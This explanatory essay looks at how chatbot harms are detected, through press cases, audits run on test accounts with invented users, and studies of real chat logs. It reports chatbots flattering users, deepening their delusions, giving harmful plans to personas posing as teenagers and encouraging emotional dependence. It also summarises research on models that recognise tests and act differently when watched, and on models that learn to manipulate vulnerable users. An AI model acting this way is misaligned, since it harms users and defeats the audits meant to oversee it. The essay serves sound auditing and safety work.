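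OpenAI announced the August measures a few days before the Brooks article appeared. The reporters had sent the company parts of the transcript, so it may have acted because it knew the article was coming. It also had other warnings. According to *Galaxy Brain*, an *Atlantic* podcast on which Hill appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had received emails about delusional episodes and had told staff to investigate.

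The press has its strongest claim to credit in Raine's case. Hayden Field, who interviewed Hill for The Verge, thought it "safe to say" that Hill's article had pushed OpenAI to publish its plans and rush out parental controls. But the lawsuit became public the same day, and OpenAI would probably have had to respond to a suit over a teenager's death even without the article. The article may have made the response faster, and it brought the case to many more people.

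Users sometimes wanted the opposite of what critics were asking for. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after attached users protested. As with Replika, the company learned how attached users were from their reaction to the removal.

A change can also do less than its announcement suggests. Character.AI's early parental controls worked only if the teenager sent a parent an invitation, and the company told Hill that few families were using them. Testing the products provides better evidence. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that a newer ChatGPT model and Claude responded cautiously to an invented user with signs of psychosis, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions. ChatGPT had received most of the bad publicity, so its result is consistent with the idea that press coverage made a difference,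 although Claude also did well after receiving much less.

California has since passed a law, SB 243, that requires chatbot companies to collect and report data on self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Fortune (2026) describes it as the first such law in the country. These data will not reveal harms that leave users content.

### The people who never become a case

In nearly all these cases, the user's satisfaction had already ended. Pierre, Setzer, Raine, Soelberg, Gavalas and Gordon had died. Irwin had been in hospital. Brooks and Small had stopped believing what ChatGPT told them and felt betrayed. The main exceptions were Torres and the others who wrote to Hill, many of them because the chatbot had told them to.

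Press investigations could miss most of the people chatbots mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose chatbots lead 10,000 people into a false belief. Of these, 100 end up in a crisis, 900 recover and feel cheated, and 9,000 remain content. If reporters hear about 5 percent of the crises, 1 percent of the people who recover, and none of those who remain content, they will have 14 cases. They would still have 14 if 90,000 people remained content.

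Brooks escaped his delusion partly because it could be tested. He expected experts to answer him, and as the weeks passed their silence puzzled him and weakened his certainty (Michigan Public, 2026). A man who believes he was an Egyptian priest in a past life, and is happier for it, isn't waiting for an expert to reply, and neither is a woman who has concluded that her husband never appreciated her.

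Official complaints miss most of these people too. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* notes that only seven complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission alleged delusions connected with a chatbot. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of its users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That estimate counts signs in messages regardless of their cause, so the gap between the two figures does not measure unreported harms.

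The number of cases reported in the press also depends on publicity. Jargon got the tip about Gavalas because of the Greenwich story, and 404 Media included an appeal for readers with experience of "AI psychosis" in the middle of an article on the subject. Brooks joined a support group, the Human Line, whose founder is interested in expanding into advocacy. If publicity raised the share of crises that reporters hear about from 5 to 20 percent, the number of reported cases would quadruple even if chatbots had become no more dangerous.

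Reporters who rely on bereaved families and court papers also miss benefits, because they seldom meet people who say a chatbot helped them. A commenter on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* complains that people often mention suicides linked to chatbots but never a peer-reviewed study in which 3 percent of the users interviewed said, without being asked, that a chatbot had prevented a suicide attempt. The study covered Replika users in 2021, before today's models, and relied on their own accounts.

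### What the cases can say about frequency and cause

Companies tend to describe the press cases as rare exceptions. Hill told The Verge that she could not say how rare they were, and that part of the answer was probably in the companies' own data. Nolan mentions researchers' estimate of at least 17 reported cases by October 2025. Such a count has no denominator and depends on who happened to contact a reporter.

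The same case can appear in both news stories and medical articles. A review in Psychiatric Times (2025) drew partly on news searches and describes itself as "necessarily anecdotal". Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues discuss Brooks and other people covered in the press in an article for clinicians. Someone who reads both the news story and the medical article may mistake one patient for two. The patients of Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist, are more independent evidence. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he had admitted a dozen people with psychosis that year after they had spent excessive time with chatbots. Most had shown him their transcripts or told him about the conversations.

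Establishing whether chatbots cause delusions is even harder. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* explains that the term is not a clinical diagnosis and covers both people who develop delusions and people whose existing delusions deepen. Masley, who is sceptical of these reports, notes that about a billion people use chatbots every week, which means many of them must already have had delusions. If one person in 5,000 has a first episode of psychosis each year, that would be 200,000 of those billion users even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have discussed their beliefs with a chatbot.

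The technology writer John Gruber (2025) raised the same doubt about Torres. He argued that Torres did not seem to have been completely stable, since he was taking ketamine, sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and had brought up the simulation theory himself. Torres and his mother said that he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality. OpenAI's reply to the article, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT touts conspiracies, pretends to communicate with metaphysical entities*, also implied that the trouble came first, saying the company wanted to stop ChatGPT from reinforcing "existing, negative behavior".

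ChatGPT could have made Torres worse even if Gruber is right that he was already vulnerable. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* argues this about chatbots in general. A transcript can also be good evidence of what prompted a particular action, even when it is weak evidence of what caused an illness. ChatGPT told Torres to stop taking particular medicines and take more of a particular drug, and he says he did. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, whatever his state of mind beforehand.

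Reporters can also reasonably answer the charge that their cases prove too little by pointing out that the cases helped researchers decide what to study. Columbia Magazine describes psychiatrists who, after dozens of press reports, began sending delusional prompts to chatbots and studying the replies. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* reports that Stanford researchers have analysed the transcripts of people who went through delusional spirals. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* mentions a plan to search British health records for similar patterns, following work in Denmark. Studies like these can supply the comparison groups that reporters lack.

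They also reflect the reporters' idea of harm. A psychiatrist who sends a chatbot messages about secret surveillance will learn how it handles delusions, but not whether it makes ordinary people slightly more self-righteous. Hill also gets emails about that kind of change. ChatGPT seems to have persuaded some of her readers that a routine dispute with a technology company, such as a mistaken $20 charge, is a scandal affecting everyone. She told The Verge that she was almost more afraid of these small effects than of the breakdowns.

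## Test accounts with invented users

Reporters learn about a chatbot's small effects only when a user happens to write to them. An investigator with a test account can instead invent a user and hold the conversation herself. She chooses what the user says, keeps the whole transcript and can repeat the test later. The test can show what a chatbot writes to that kind of user, but an invented user has no beliefs to change, so it can't show what a real one would then think or do.

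### From housing tests to sock puppets

The method comes from tests of landlords and employers. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audits to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers equally good CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed testing websites in a similar way. In their "sock puppet audit", programs pose as users with different characteristics, and researchers compare what the site shows each of them.

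They wanted such tests partly because a website can satisfy its users and still mislead them. Someone who looks up a symptom might be as happy with Google's own health page as with one from the Mayo Clinic, and wouldn't notice that Google always listed its own page first.

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that sock puppets would often be practical, mainly because false accounts might break American computer-crime law. They preferred to recruit people as testers. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) still included the sock puppet audit among six methods it described for regulators. Chatbot tests now use both programs and people.

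### How an auditor runs a test

Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot encourages lonely people to break off contact with relatives. She starts by writing a persona, such as a 34-year-old woman who lives alone, has few friends and has quarrelled with her sister over their mother's care. She takes the details from research or real accounts of such quarrels, because she would learn little from a persona who resembles no real user. Then she opens an account with the persona's age and keeps the default settings.

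If the product adapts to its users, the test account may also need a history. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) built profiles that signalled a particular race or gender, and described how to train and verify them. An auditor could talk to a chatbot about the invented user's life for a few weeks and then check what it remembers.

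Next, the tester decides what to type. With a fixed script, she can send every chatbot the same messages, but by the third message the script may no longer fit the replies. If she improvises, the conversation is more natural but nobody can repeat it exactly. Some auditors have another AI model play the user, which makes it practical to run thousands of conversations.

She runs the conversation repeatedly because a chatbot can answer the same message differently. She decides in advance how to grade the transcripts, for example by whether the chatbot recommended breaking off contact without first suggesting that the sisters talk. Ideally, the graders don't know which persona a transcript came from.

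Finally, she repeats everything with a control persona, who tells the same story but has a husband and plenty of friends. This checks whether the chatbot answers everybody the same way. Suppose it recommends a break to the lonely woman in 50 percent of conversations but to the control persona in only 25 percent. Loneliness then seems to affect the advice. The auditor would need about 55 conversations with each persona to detect that difference reliably, by the formula used earlier for the fuel-tax survey.

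### Invented voters and invented teenagers

A chatbot's advice is easiest to grade when the invented user has a known right answer. Before the general election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority invented voters whose views matched particular parties and asked four chatbots which party suited each of them. In more than half of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. They hardly ever recommended some other parties, even to voters invented to match those parties. A real voter would have had little reason to doubt the advice, since few people know which party's programme is closest to their own views. But real voters hold mixtures of opinions that match no party exactly, so the share who would get bad advice could be higher or lower than in the test.

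Advice to a troubled teenager can't be checked against an answer key, so testers have to decide for themselves what counts as harmful. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, registered three ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds. "Bridget" was depressed, "Sophie" was fixated on losing weight, and "Brad" wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each persona, followed up on some of ChatGPT's suggestions, and talked to it for up to two hours. ChatGPT gave Bridget and Brad harmful advice within two minutes and Sophie within 20.

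The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts to ChatGPT's API 20 times and graded the 1,200 replies by hand. They judged 638, or 53 percent, harmful. In a report carried by PBS, Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personal plans for it. OpenAI responds in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who express harmful thoughts to talk to a professional or someone close to them, and that it is developing better ways to detect distress.

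The 53 percent figure comes from the API, not from the teenagers' accounts, so ChatGPT had no registered age to go by, only whatever the prompt revealed. Because Vilcarino attributes all 1,200 replies to conversations with the invented teenagers, readers could easily misread the figure as showing that OpenAI's software treated the sender as a child each time. The three recorded conversations are better evidence of how ChatGPT responds to a user it treats as a child, but three is a small sample.

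The figure is also a share of replies, although one of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's headings calls it a share of prompts. ChatGPT might have given harmful replies to every prompt about half the time, or to about half the prompts every time. The difference affects the margin of error, which would be about 3 percentage points either way if the 1,200 replies were all independent. If each prompt got the same grade all 20 times, the researchers would in effect have 60 observations and a margin of about 13 points. Neither margin applies to how often real teenagers get harmful replies, because the researchers chose prompts that reflected severe risks.

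The group later worked with CNN to compare ten chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that in November and December 2025, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios about planned violence. Eight of the chatbots regularly gave some help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the violence. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange.

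Every chatbot in this test faced the same invented boys, a control that the 2025 test lacked. A company can hardly argue that the scenarios made refusal impossible when a rival's chatbot refused. Gizmodo thought the findings were limited in scope and statistical rigour, which is fair for chatbots near the middle of the ranking. The researchers had just over 700 replies, or about 70 per chatbot, so the margin of error for each is as much as 12 percentage points. That is far too small to explain the gap between a chatbot that nearly always helped and one that usually refused.

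All of this content is obviously alarming, so graders could recognise most of it from a single reply. A chatbot that slowly turns a woman against her sister would be much harder to grade.

### No alerts on new accounts

*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the American group Common Sense Media, used invented teenagers to check specific promises made by OpenAI. On 18 August, the company announced a version of ChatGPT with extra protections for 13- to 17-year-olds. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for all under-18s.

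OpenAI says it will notify a parent whose account is linked to their teenager's if its systems flag a "high-risk" conversation. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent account, and divided them among four personas in crises involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations were all explicit and lasted between a few minutes and an hour, but no parent account received an alert.

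Alerts did arrive on two accounts that the testers had used for weeks.

| | New accounts | 13-year-old's account before the launch | 13-year-old's account after the launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subscription | Free | Paid | Paid |
| Use | One conversation of up to an hour each | 990 prompts over several weeks | 450 prompts, many conditions |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis response | Explicit disclosures throughout | 541 | 251 |
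| Alerts | None | Two, after three hours and three days | Two, both within an hour |

Common Sense Media inferred that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history and not on how serious a message is.

OpenAI objected to the method. It told the group that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and later added this to a help page. In KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, an NPR report, a company spokesperson says the testers "didn't wait long enough". Tom Siegel, who led the testing, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

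The strength of Siegel's reply depends on how many accounts "several" means. Suppose OpenAI's system would normally send an alert in half of such conversations. If four accounts had been linked for long enough, the chance of no alerts on any of them would be 6 percent, so the lack of alerts would be suggestive. With ten such accounts, the chance would be one in a thousand. Common Sense Media reports only that some accounts were linked for less than three hours and others for more.

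Even if OpenAI's objection fails, something other than account history could explain the difference in alerts. The older accounts were on paid subscriptions, while the new ones were free. The testers also sent the older accounts far more crisis messages. Those accounts produced four alerts from 792 prompts that called for a crisis response, about one in 200. Suppose the new accounts received 240 such messages in total, and every message on any account had the same chance of setting off an alert. There would then be about a 30 percent chance of no alerts on the new accounts. This calculation is crude because messages in one conversation are not independent, but it shows that the pattern could arise even if account history had no effect on OpenAI's system.

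To separate these explanations, the testers could link a set of identical accounts, wait a day, use half of them for homework for several weeks, and then have the same crisis conversation on all of them. Common Sense Media is reasonably extrapolating from accounts with no history when it suggests that a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months of homework may be no better protected than one with a new account.

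Whichever explanation is right, a parent may hear nothing if a child opens an account one afternoon and talks about suicide for an hour that evening. OpenAI's reply about the waiting period confirms this for the first few hours.

### What changed after the launch

The testers also compared ChatGPT's replies before and after the launch. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for the name of a crisis hotline, a professional or another source of help. The share of replies that gave any of these fell from 77 to 74 percent, which could easily be chance. The share that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent, which probably wasn't chance. But replies more often encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult, up from 87 to 94 percent.

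These comparisons can't show that the teenage version caused the changes, because OpenAI may have replaced the underlying model between July and September, as Common Sense Media acknowledges. Testing ordinary adult accounts with the same prompts at both times would have helped to separate the effects of the teenage version from those of a new model.

Another part of the test included something close to a control persona. The testers sent 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that the psychiatrists judged to need no crisis response, and ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in 27 of its replies. Some referrals therefore had little to do with danger, and the testers worry that teenagers may stop reading them. A test limited to prompts from teenagers in danger would have missed this problem, because every referral would have counted as a success.

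One part of the test came closer to detecting a harm that a contented user would not report. When a tester told ChatGPT that her friends thought she talked to it too much, it agreed that their concern was reasonable but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It gave the same reply before and after the launch, although OpenAI's rules for under-18s warn against encouraging emotional dependence. ChatGPT usually directed testers to a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, such as an aggressive brother, but rarely did so when the risk was attachment to ChatGPT itself. A teenager who enjoyed the chats would have no reason to compare the two kinds of reply. But one friendly sentence is weak evidence of dependence, and without real teenagers to follow, the testers could not see whether any became dependent.

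The group has conflicting motives. It campaigns for children's safety online and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. According to Business Today, it also discloses that the institute that ran the test takes money from industry, including the OpenAI Foundation and companies whose products it evaluates. That funding would be expected to make the institute more lenient toward OpenAI, so the harsh rating is, if anything, a sign of independence. The funding would matter more if the institute had rated OpenAI well and a rival badly. OpenAI saw a draft and could correct facts but had no say over the ratings.

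### Persuasive techniques in nearly every reply

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) set out to measure persuasion itself, unlike the tests above, and used 6,000 simulated conversations. The researchers took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects, and turned each into a question. An AI model then played a user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional, and talked to one of five chatbots. The researchers told the chatbots to be as persuasive as possible in half the conversations and gave them only minimal instructions in the other half.

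They had another AI model mark which of 40 persuasive techniques appeared in each reply. All but three of the 7,657 chatbot replies contained at least one, compared with 63.4 percent of 372 popular human replies to the original Reddit posts.

However, the list of persuasion techniques is broad. The most common technique was the logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9 percent of the chatbots' replies. A chatbot makes a logical appeal when, for example, it tells someone to see a doctor because a symptom has lasted three weeks. People usually want this kind of persuasion when they ask for advice. Poungpeth and colleagues also warn that a reply can contain a technique without being persuasive.

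Length may explain part of the gap between chatbots and people. Suppose every sentence, whoever wrote it, had an independent 20 percent chance of containing a listed technique. A five-sentence comment would have a 67 percent chance of containing at least one, and a 35-sentence reply would have a 99.96 percent chance. Both figures are very close to those observed. These lengths are invented, but chatbots tend to write more than people on Reddit. Counting techniques per hundred words would be a fairer comparison.

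This measure flagged all but three of 7,657 replies, so it can't help an auditor pick out the harmful ones. If one reply in a hundred steers its reader badly, about one in a hundred of the flagged replies does too.

An auditor can learn more from the mix of techniques. Encouragement appeared in 53.1 percent of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6 percent overall, and Qwen3 gave more affirmation and emotional support than the other models. Both patterns might lead her to look for sycophancy. When the researchers told the models to persuade, framing (presenting a matter selectively) rose by 18.4 percentage points, while invitations to reflect fell by 17.6 points to 3.7 percent. A shopping assistant that suddenly stopped inviting customers to think things over would be worth a closer look, though the cause could be harmless, such as a company instruction to be brief.

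The same approach might miss a company that wanted to avoid attention. When Salvi and colleagues told their shopping assistants to conceal their intent, the assistants toned down their most obvious tactics but still steered many customers.

### Accounts without a past

Most test accounts are new, while many real users have talked to the same chatbot for months. In the Princeton study, memory hardly changed ChatGPT's answers about Senate races, but those were isolated questions about public figures. Memory seems likely to matter more when someone asks about a marriage she has been describing to the chatbot for months.

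An account's history can also distort the results. One of the 13-year-old's accounts in Common Sense Media's test covered 13 clinical conditions in a few weeks, from ADHD to psychosis, a history no real child has. ChatGPT's memory was switched on, so the messages about psychosis might have affected its replies about eating, and the test could not show whether they did. Giving each condition its own account would be more realistic but would cost many times as much.

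An account's history can also fail to have the effect the company describes. OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. The testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and spent seven days sending about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. They also told ChatGPT they were 13. It acknowledged that age in its replies but never switched them to the teenage version. A persona was ideal for this test because the testers knew what should have happened. But seven days may have been too short, and only OpenAI knows how long its system needs.

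### Conversations that go on for weeks

Allan Brooks's delusion about mathematics grew over 21 days. Few test conversations last longer than two hours, and most last a few minutes. Vilcarino quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying that companies find it harder to maintain their safeguards the longer a chat continues. OpenAI admitted something similar in August 2025. Short tests therefore tend to make chatbots look safer than they are for the people who use them most.

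Longer tests take more work partly because conversations branch. If a user could plausibly respond to each reply in three ways, ten turns would give 59,049 possible conversations. A tester follows a handful of them, and her choices may decide the outcome. She may keep pressing and get a harmful reply that a less determined user would never see, or give up politely and miss one.

An AI model can stand in for a user through hundreds of turns, but only if it behaves as a person would. Poungpeth and colleagues found that the simulated user's style made little difference to the chatbots' techniques. Chatbots may respond to all sorts of people in much the same way, or the 15 user styles, all played by an AI model, may have been less varied than 15 people. Poungpeth and colleagues also warn that simulated users may resemble people from only some parts of the world.

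### Graders who disagree

People who read the transcripts don't always agree about what they see. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Poungpeth and colleagues had two experts mark persuasive techniques in 53 chatbot replies. The experts' kappa was 0.85 when every decision counted equally but 0.60 when every technique counted equally. This suggests that they agreed well on common techniques and less well on rare ones, which may matter most to an auditor looking for manipulation.

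The researchers then used the experts' marks to choose an AI grader, because there were thousands of conversations, too many to read by hand. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the five models they were testing. A model might overlook its own habits, but the count was so close to total that this could make little difference.

Common Sense Media did not calculate agreement between its graders. This is a problem mainly for its finding that ChatGPT talks like a friend, because one reader may hear friendship in "I'm glad you told me" where another hears ordinary politeness. It matters less for whether a reply named a hotline, since two people would nearly always give the same answer.

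Even a good grader produces many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose one reply in a hundred is manipulative, and a grader catches 80 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 replies, she would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 495. Only about one in seven of her flags would be right, and a critic could embarrass an auditor who reported all 575 flagged replies as manipulative.

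### Models that recognise a test

Sandvig and colleagues point out that an audit works only if the people being audited don't know about it. In a chatbot test, the company might identify the test account, as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory emissions tests, or the model might recognise the test from the messages (evaluation awareness).

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models may do better.

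A model's ability to recognise a test matters to an auditor only if it changes how the model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI models for covert rule-breaking and found less of it when the models' written reasoning treated the situation as a test. The same may not be true of flattery, because a model that doesn't treat flattery as misconduct has no reason to suppress it during a test.

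If models do behave better when a conversation looks like a test, a bad result from a test account is still good evidence of harm, but a clean result is less reassuring, since ordinary users may be getting worse responses. Test accounts can also overstate harm, because a model that treats an exaggerated child persona as a fictional character may write things it would withhold from a real child.

Testers can make their messages look more natural by using slang and misspelt words, as Common Sense Media's testers did. But those testers also sent hundreds of messages about one crisis after another from a single account, a pattern that OpenAI's systems might have detected as unusual however natural each message looked.

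### Users whom the personas do not resemble

A chatbot might also treat most people well and manipulate only those who are susceptible. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this could happen without anyone intending it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models to win approval from simulated users. When only 2 percent were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Measures meant to prevent this during training helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

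These experiments used simulated people and don't show that any commercial chatbot does the same. But the conditions for it exist outside the laboratory. Common Sense Media's testers were deep in a conversation about psychosis when ChatGPT presented two replies and asked which one they preferred. OpenAI was evidently collecting preferences from users in such conversations, though the test doesn't show how it used them.

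Suppose a chatbot manipulates 2 percent of its users, and an auditor creates 50 personas at random from the whole population of users. Each persona has a 98 percent chance of falling outside the targeted group, so the chance that all 50 do is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

She would miss the manipulation more than a third of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one targeted user, she would need 149 personas. If the chatbot manipulated targeted users in only half their conversations, and she tried each persona once, she would need 299.

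She could do much better by choosing personas deliberately, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did when it invented three teenagers with well-known vulnerabilities. This works only if she guesses the right trait. Sandvig and colleagues point out that panels of real users have the same problem, because researchers won't detect mistreatment if the panel doesn't include the people being mistreated. A chatbot that learned from approval might target a combination of traits that no one had thought of, such as recently retired men who apologise a lot. Even ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations.

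An auditor who includes a targeted persona still has to notice that the chatbot treats it differently. If only one transcript in 50 is strange, she might reasonably attribute it to chance, since chatbots vary from one conversation to the next. To find out, she would have to run that persona again many times, then change one trait at a time until the strange replies stopped.

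## Evidence from real conversations

Real conversations can show how often people get harmful replies, and they sometimes give hints about what people do with those replies. Test accounts can't show either. Users have copies of their own conversations, a few archives hold ones that people have made public, and the chatbot companies have nearly all the rest.

### Nineteen histories from people who reported harm

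In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat histories of 19 people who, like Allan Brooks, had shown signs of delusion while talking to a chatbot. The Stanford-led team advertised for volunteers between September 2025 and January 2026. The Human Line Project, the support group Brooks had joined, also gave the team chat histories after removing identifying details. Some participants had already appeared in news stories, so the study and the press investigations describe some of the same people.

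The histories contained 391,562 messages, too many for the researchers to read closely, so they wrote codes for things a message might do, such as express suicidal thoughts or claim that the chatbot has feelings. The team, which included a psychiatrist, developed the codes by reading the histories together and cut the list from 53 to 28. They then used one of Google's Gemini models to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it.

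The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 percent of their messages and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent. More than 45 percent of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed signs of delusion. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both talk longer and exchange more romantic messages.

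When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7 percent of cases and encouraged it in a third. One passage of the paper puts encouragement at 17 percent, perhaps mistakenly repeating the discouragement figure. The conference version, by Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), keeps the figure of a third.

These participants or their families considered the chatbot harmful by the time they shared the histories, but many of the messages date from when the users were still pleased with it. One user thanked the chatbot for being "the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for". Researchers can therefore use donated histories to study what happens before a person notices a harm, but only if that person or a relative eventually noticed it.

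The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, and the researchers left out histories that showed no sign of delusion. Some of the codes also describe normal behaviour. One sycophancy code, which applied to 36.3 percent of the chatbots' messages, covers replies that rephrase what the user has said to show understanding, as good listeners also do. Moore and colleagues say their codes can't be used to tell delusional conversations from others.

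They also found that the software made many mistakes. Two researchers read every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. This check couldn't find messages the software had missed. For the code about chatbots misrepresenting their own abilities, the software agreed with people barely more often than it would have by chance, with a kappa of 0.08.

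Moore and colleagues therefore recommend caution about any percentage that comes from automated analysis of chats, including those that AI companies publish. They suggest using their own tool only to produce broad statistics or to choose messages for a person to read.

### Conversations that anyone can read

For its 2025 analysis of ChatGPT, *The Washington Post*, like *The Wall Street Journal*, used conversations that people had shared through public links, so it didn't need volunteers. It downloaded 93,268 conversations that the Internet Archive had preserved, dating from June 2024 to August 2025, and analysed the 47,000 that were mainly in English. According to an extract from *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for* (2025), more than one in ten were abstract discussions of subjects such as the user's ideas for medical breakthroughs or beliefs about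 the nature of reality.

Like the *Journal*'s collection, this one was not a random sample, so that figure may be far from the share among all conversations. If only 1 percent of ChatGPT conversations were of this type, but users were 11 times as likely to share them as other conversations, they would make up 10 percent of the shared ones. People are presumably less likely to share a chat about a failing marriage. Slashdot notes that some users may not have known their conversations would be publicly preserved.

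People also can't read enough conversations to find rare harms reliably. The *Post*'s staff classified 500 conversations by hand, which is enough to estimate how common a popular topic is. But if a chatbot seriously misled users in one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 500 would have a 61 percent chance of containing no examples.

WildChat, a research collection from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, avoids some of these problems. The institute offered free access to chatbots built on OpenAI's models to people who agreed to let it record and publish their conversations, so users did not choose which chats to share. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* describes an earlier *Post* analysis of WildChat's million conversations. In a random sample of 458, 21 percent were creative writing or role play, 18 percent were homework help and 7 percent were coding.

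According to the *Post*, as quoted in beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, researchers consider WildChat largely representative of how people use chatbots. That may be true for topics such as homework but not for personal disclosures. People who know that a research institute will publish their words may not tell a chatbot about their marriage, and those who do probably won't return to the same public website every night for months. WildChat's great advantage is that anyone can download it and check somebody else's count. OpenAI's researchers used some of its messages to test their software against human judgment.

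### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Companies can study conversations that users never chose to share. *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked at Anthropic, is the fullest published example. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

The researchers were looking for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or write a public comment for her that doesn't reflect her view.

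The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for these distortions. One Claude model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the potential for each form of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, it would rate a conversation as severe if Claude had confirmed a delusion about a government plot. Another step grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' private chats.

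The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude wrote. To find out what users thought of these interactions, they took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

| | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations with severe potential for distortion | 0.076% | Lower, but above 0.01% | Lower, but above 0.01% |
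| Conversations with signs of actual distortion | 0.048% | None found | 0.018% |
| Thumbs-up rate where the potential was moderate or severe | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Thumbs-up rate where there were signs of actual distortion | Above average | Well below average | Well below average |

Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 showed severe potential for distorted beliefs. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development.

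When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and rarely by inventing facts. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Among the severe cases, Claude told users that strangers were stalking them or that their partners were narcissists. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it immediately.

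If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and one in 1,000 was seriously misleading, there would be 100,000 seriously misleading conversations a day, or 36.5 million a year. They would affect about 700,000 people if each had one such conversation a week, or 36.5 million people, most of whom might never notice, if nobody had more than one a year. Sharma and colleagues make a similar calculation with their measured rate and get 76,000 conversations a day. They caution that other companies' chatbots may have different rates because their models and users differ.

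### Why people rated misleading conversations highly

The ratings are the best direct evidence so far that people can be satisfied with ordinary chatbot conversations that harm them. People who sent a message and regretted it gave Claude lower ratings, so a company that studied its worst-rated conversations would probably find some of these cases. But people who had adopted a false belief rated their conversations better than average. A company that looked only at complaints and low ratings would tend to miss these cases, and training a model to earn high ratings might make them more common.

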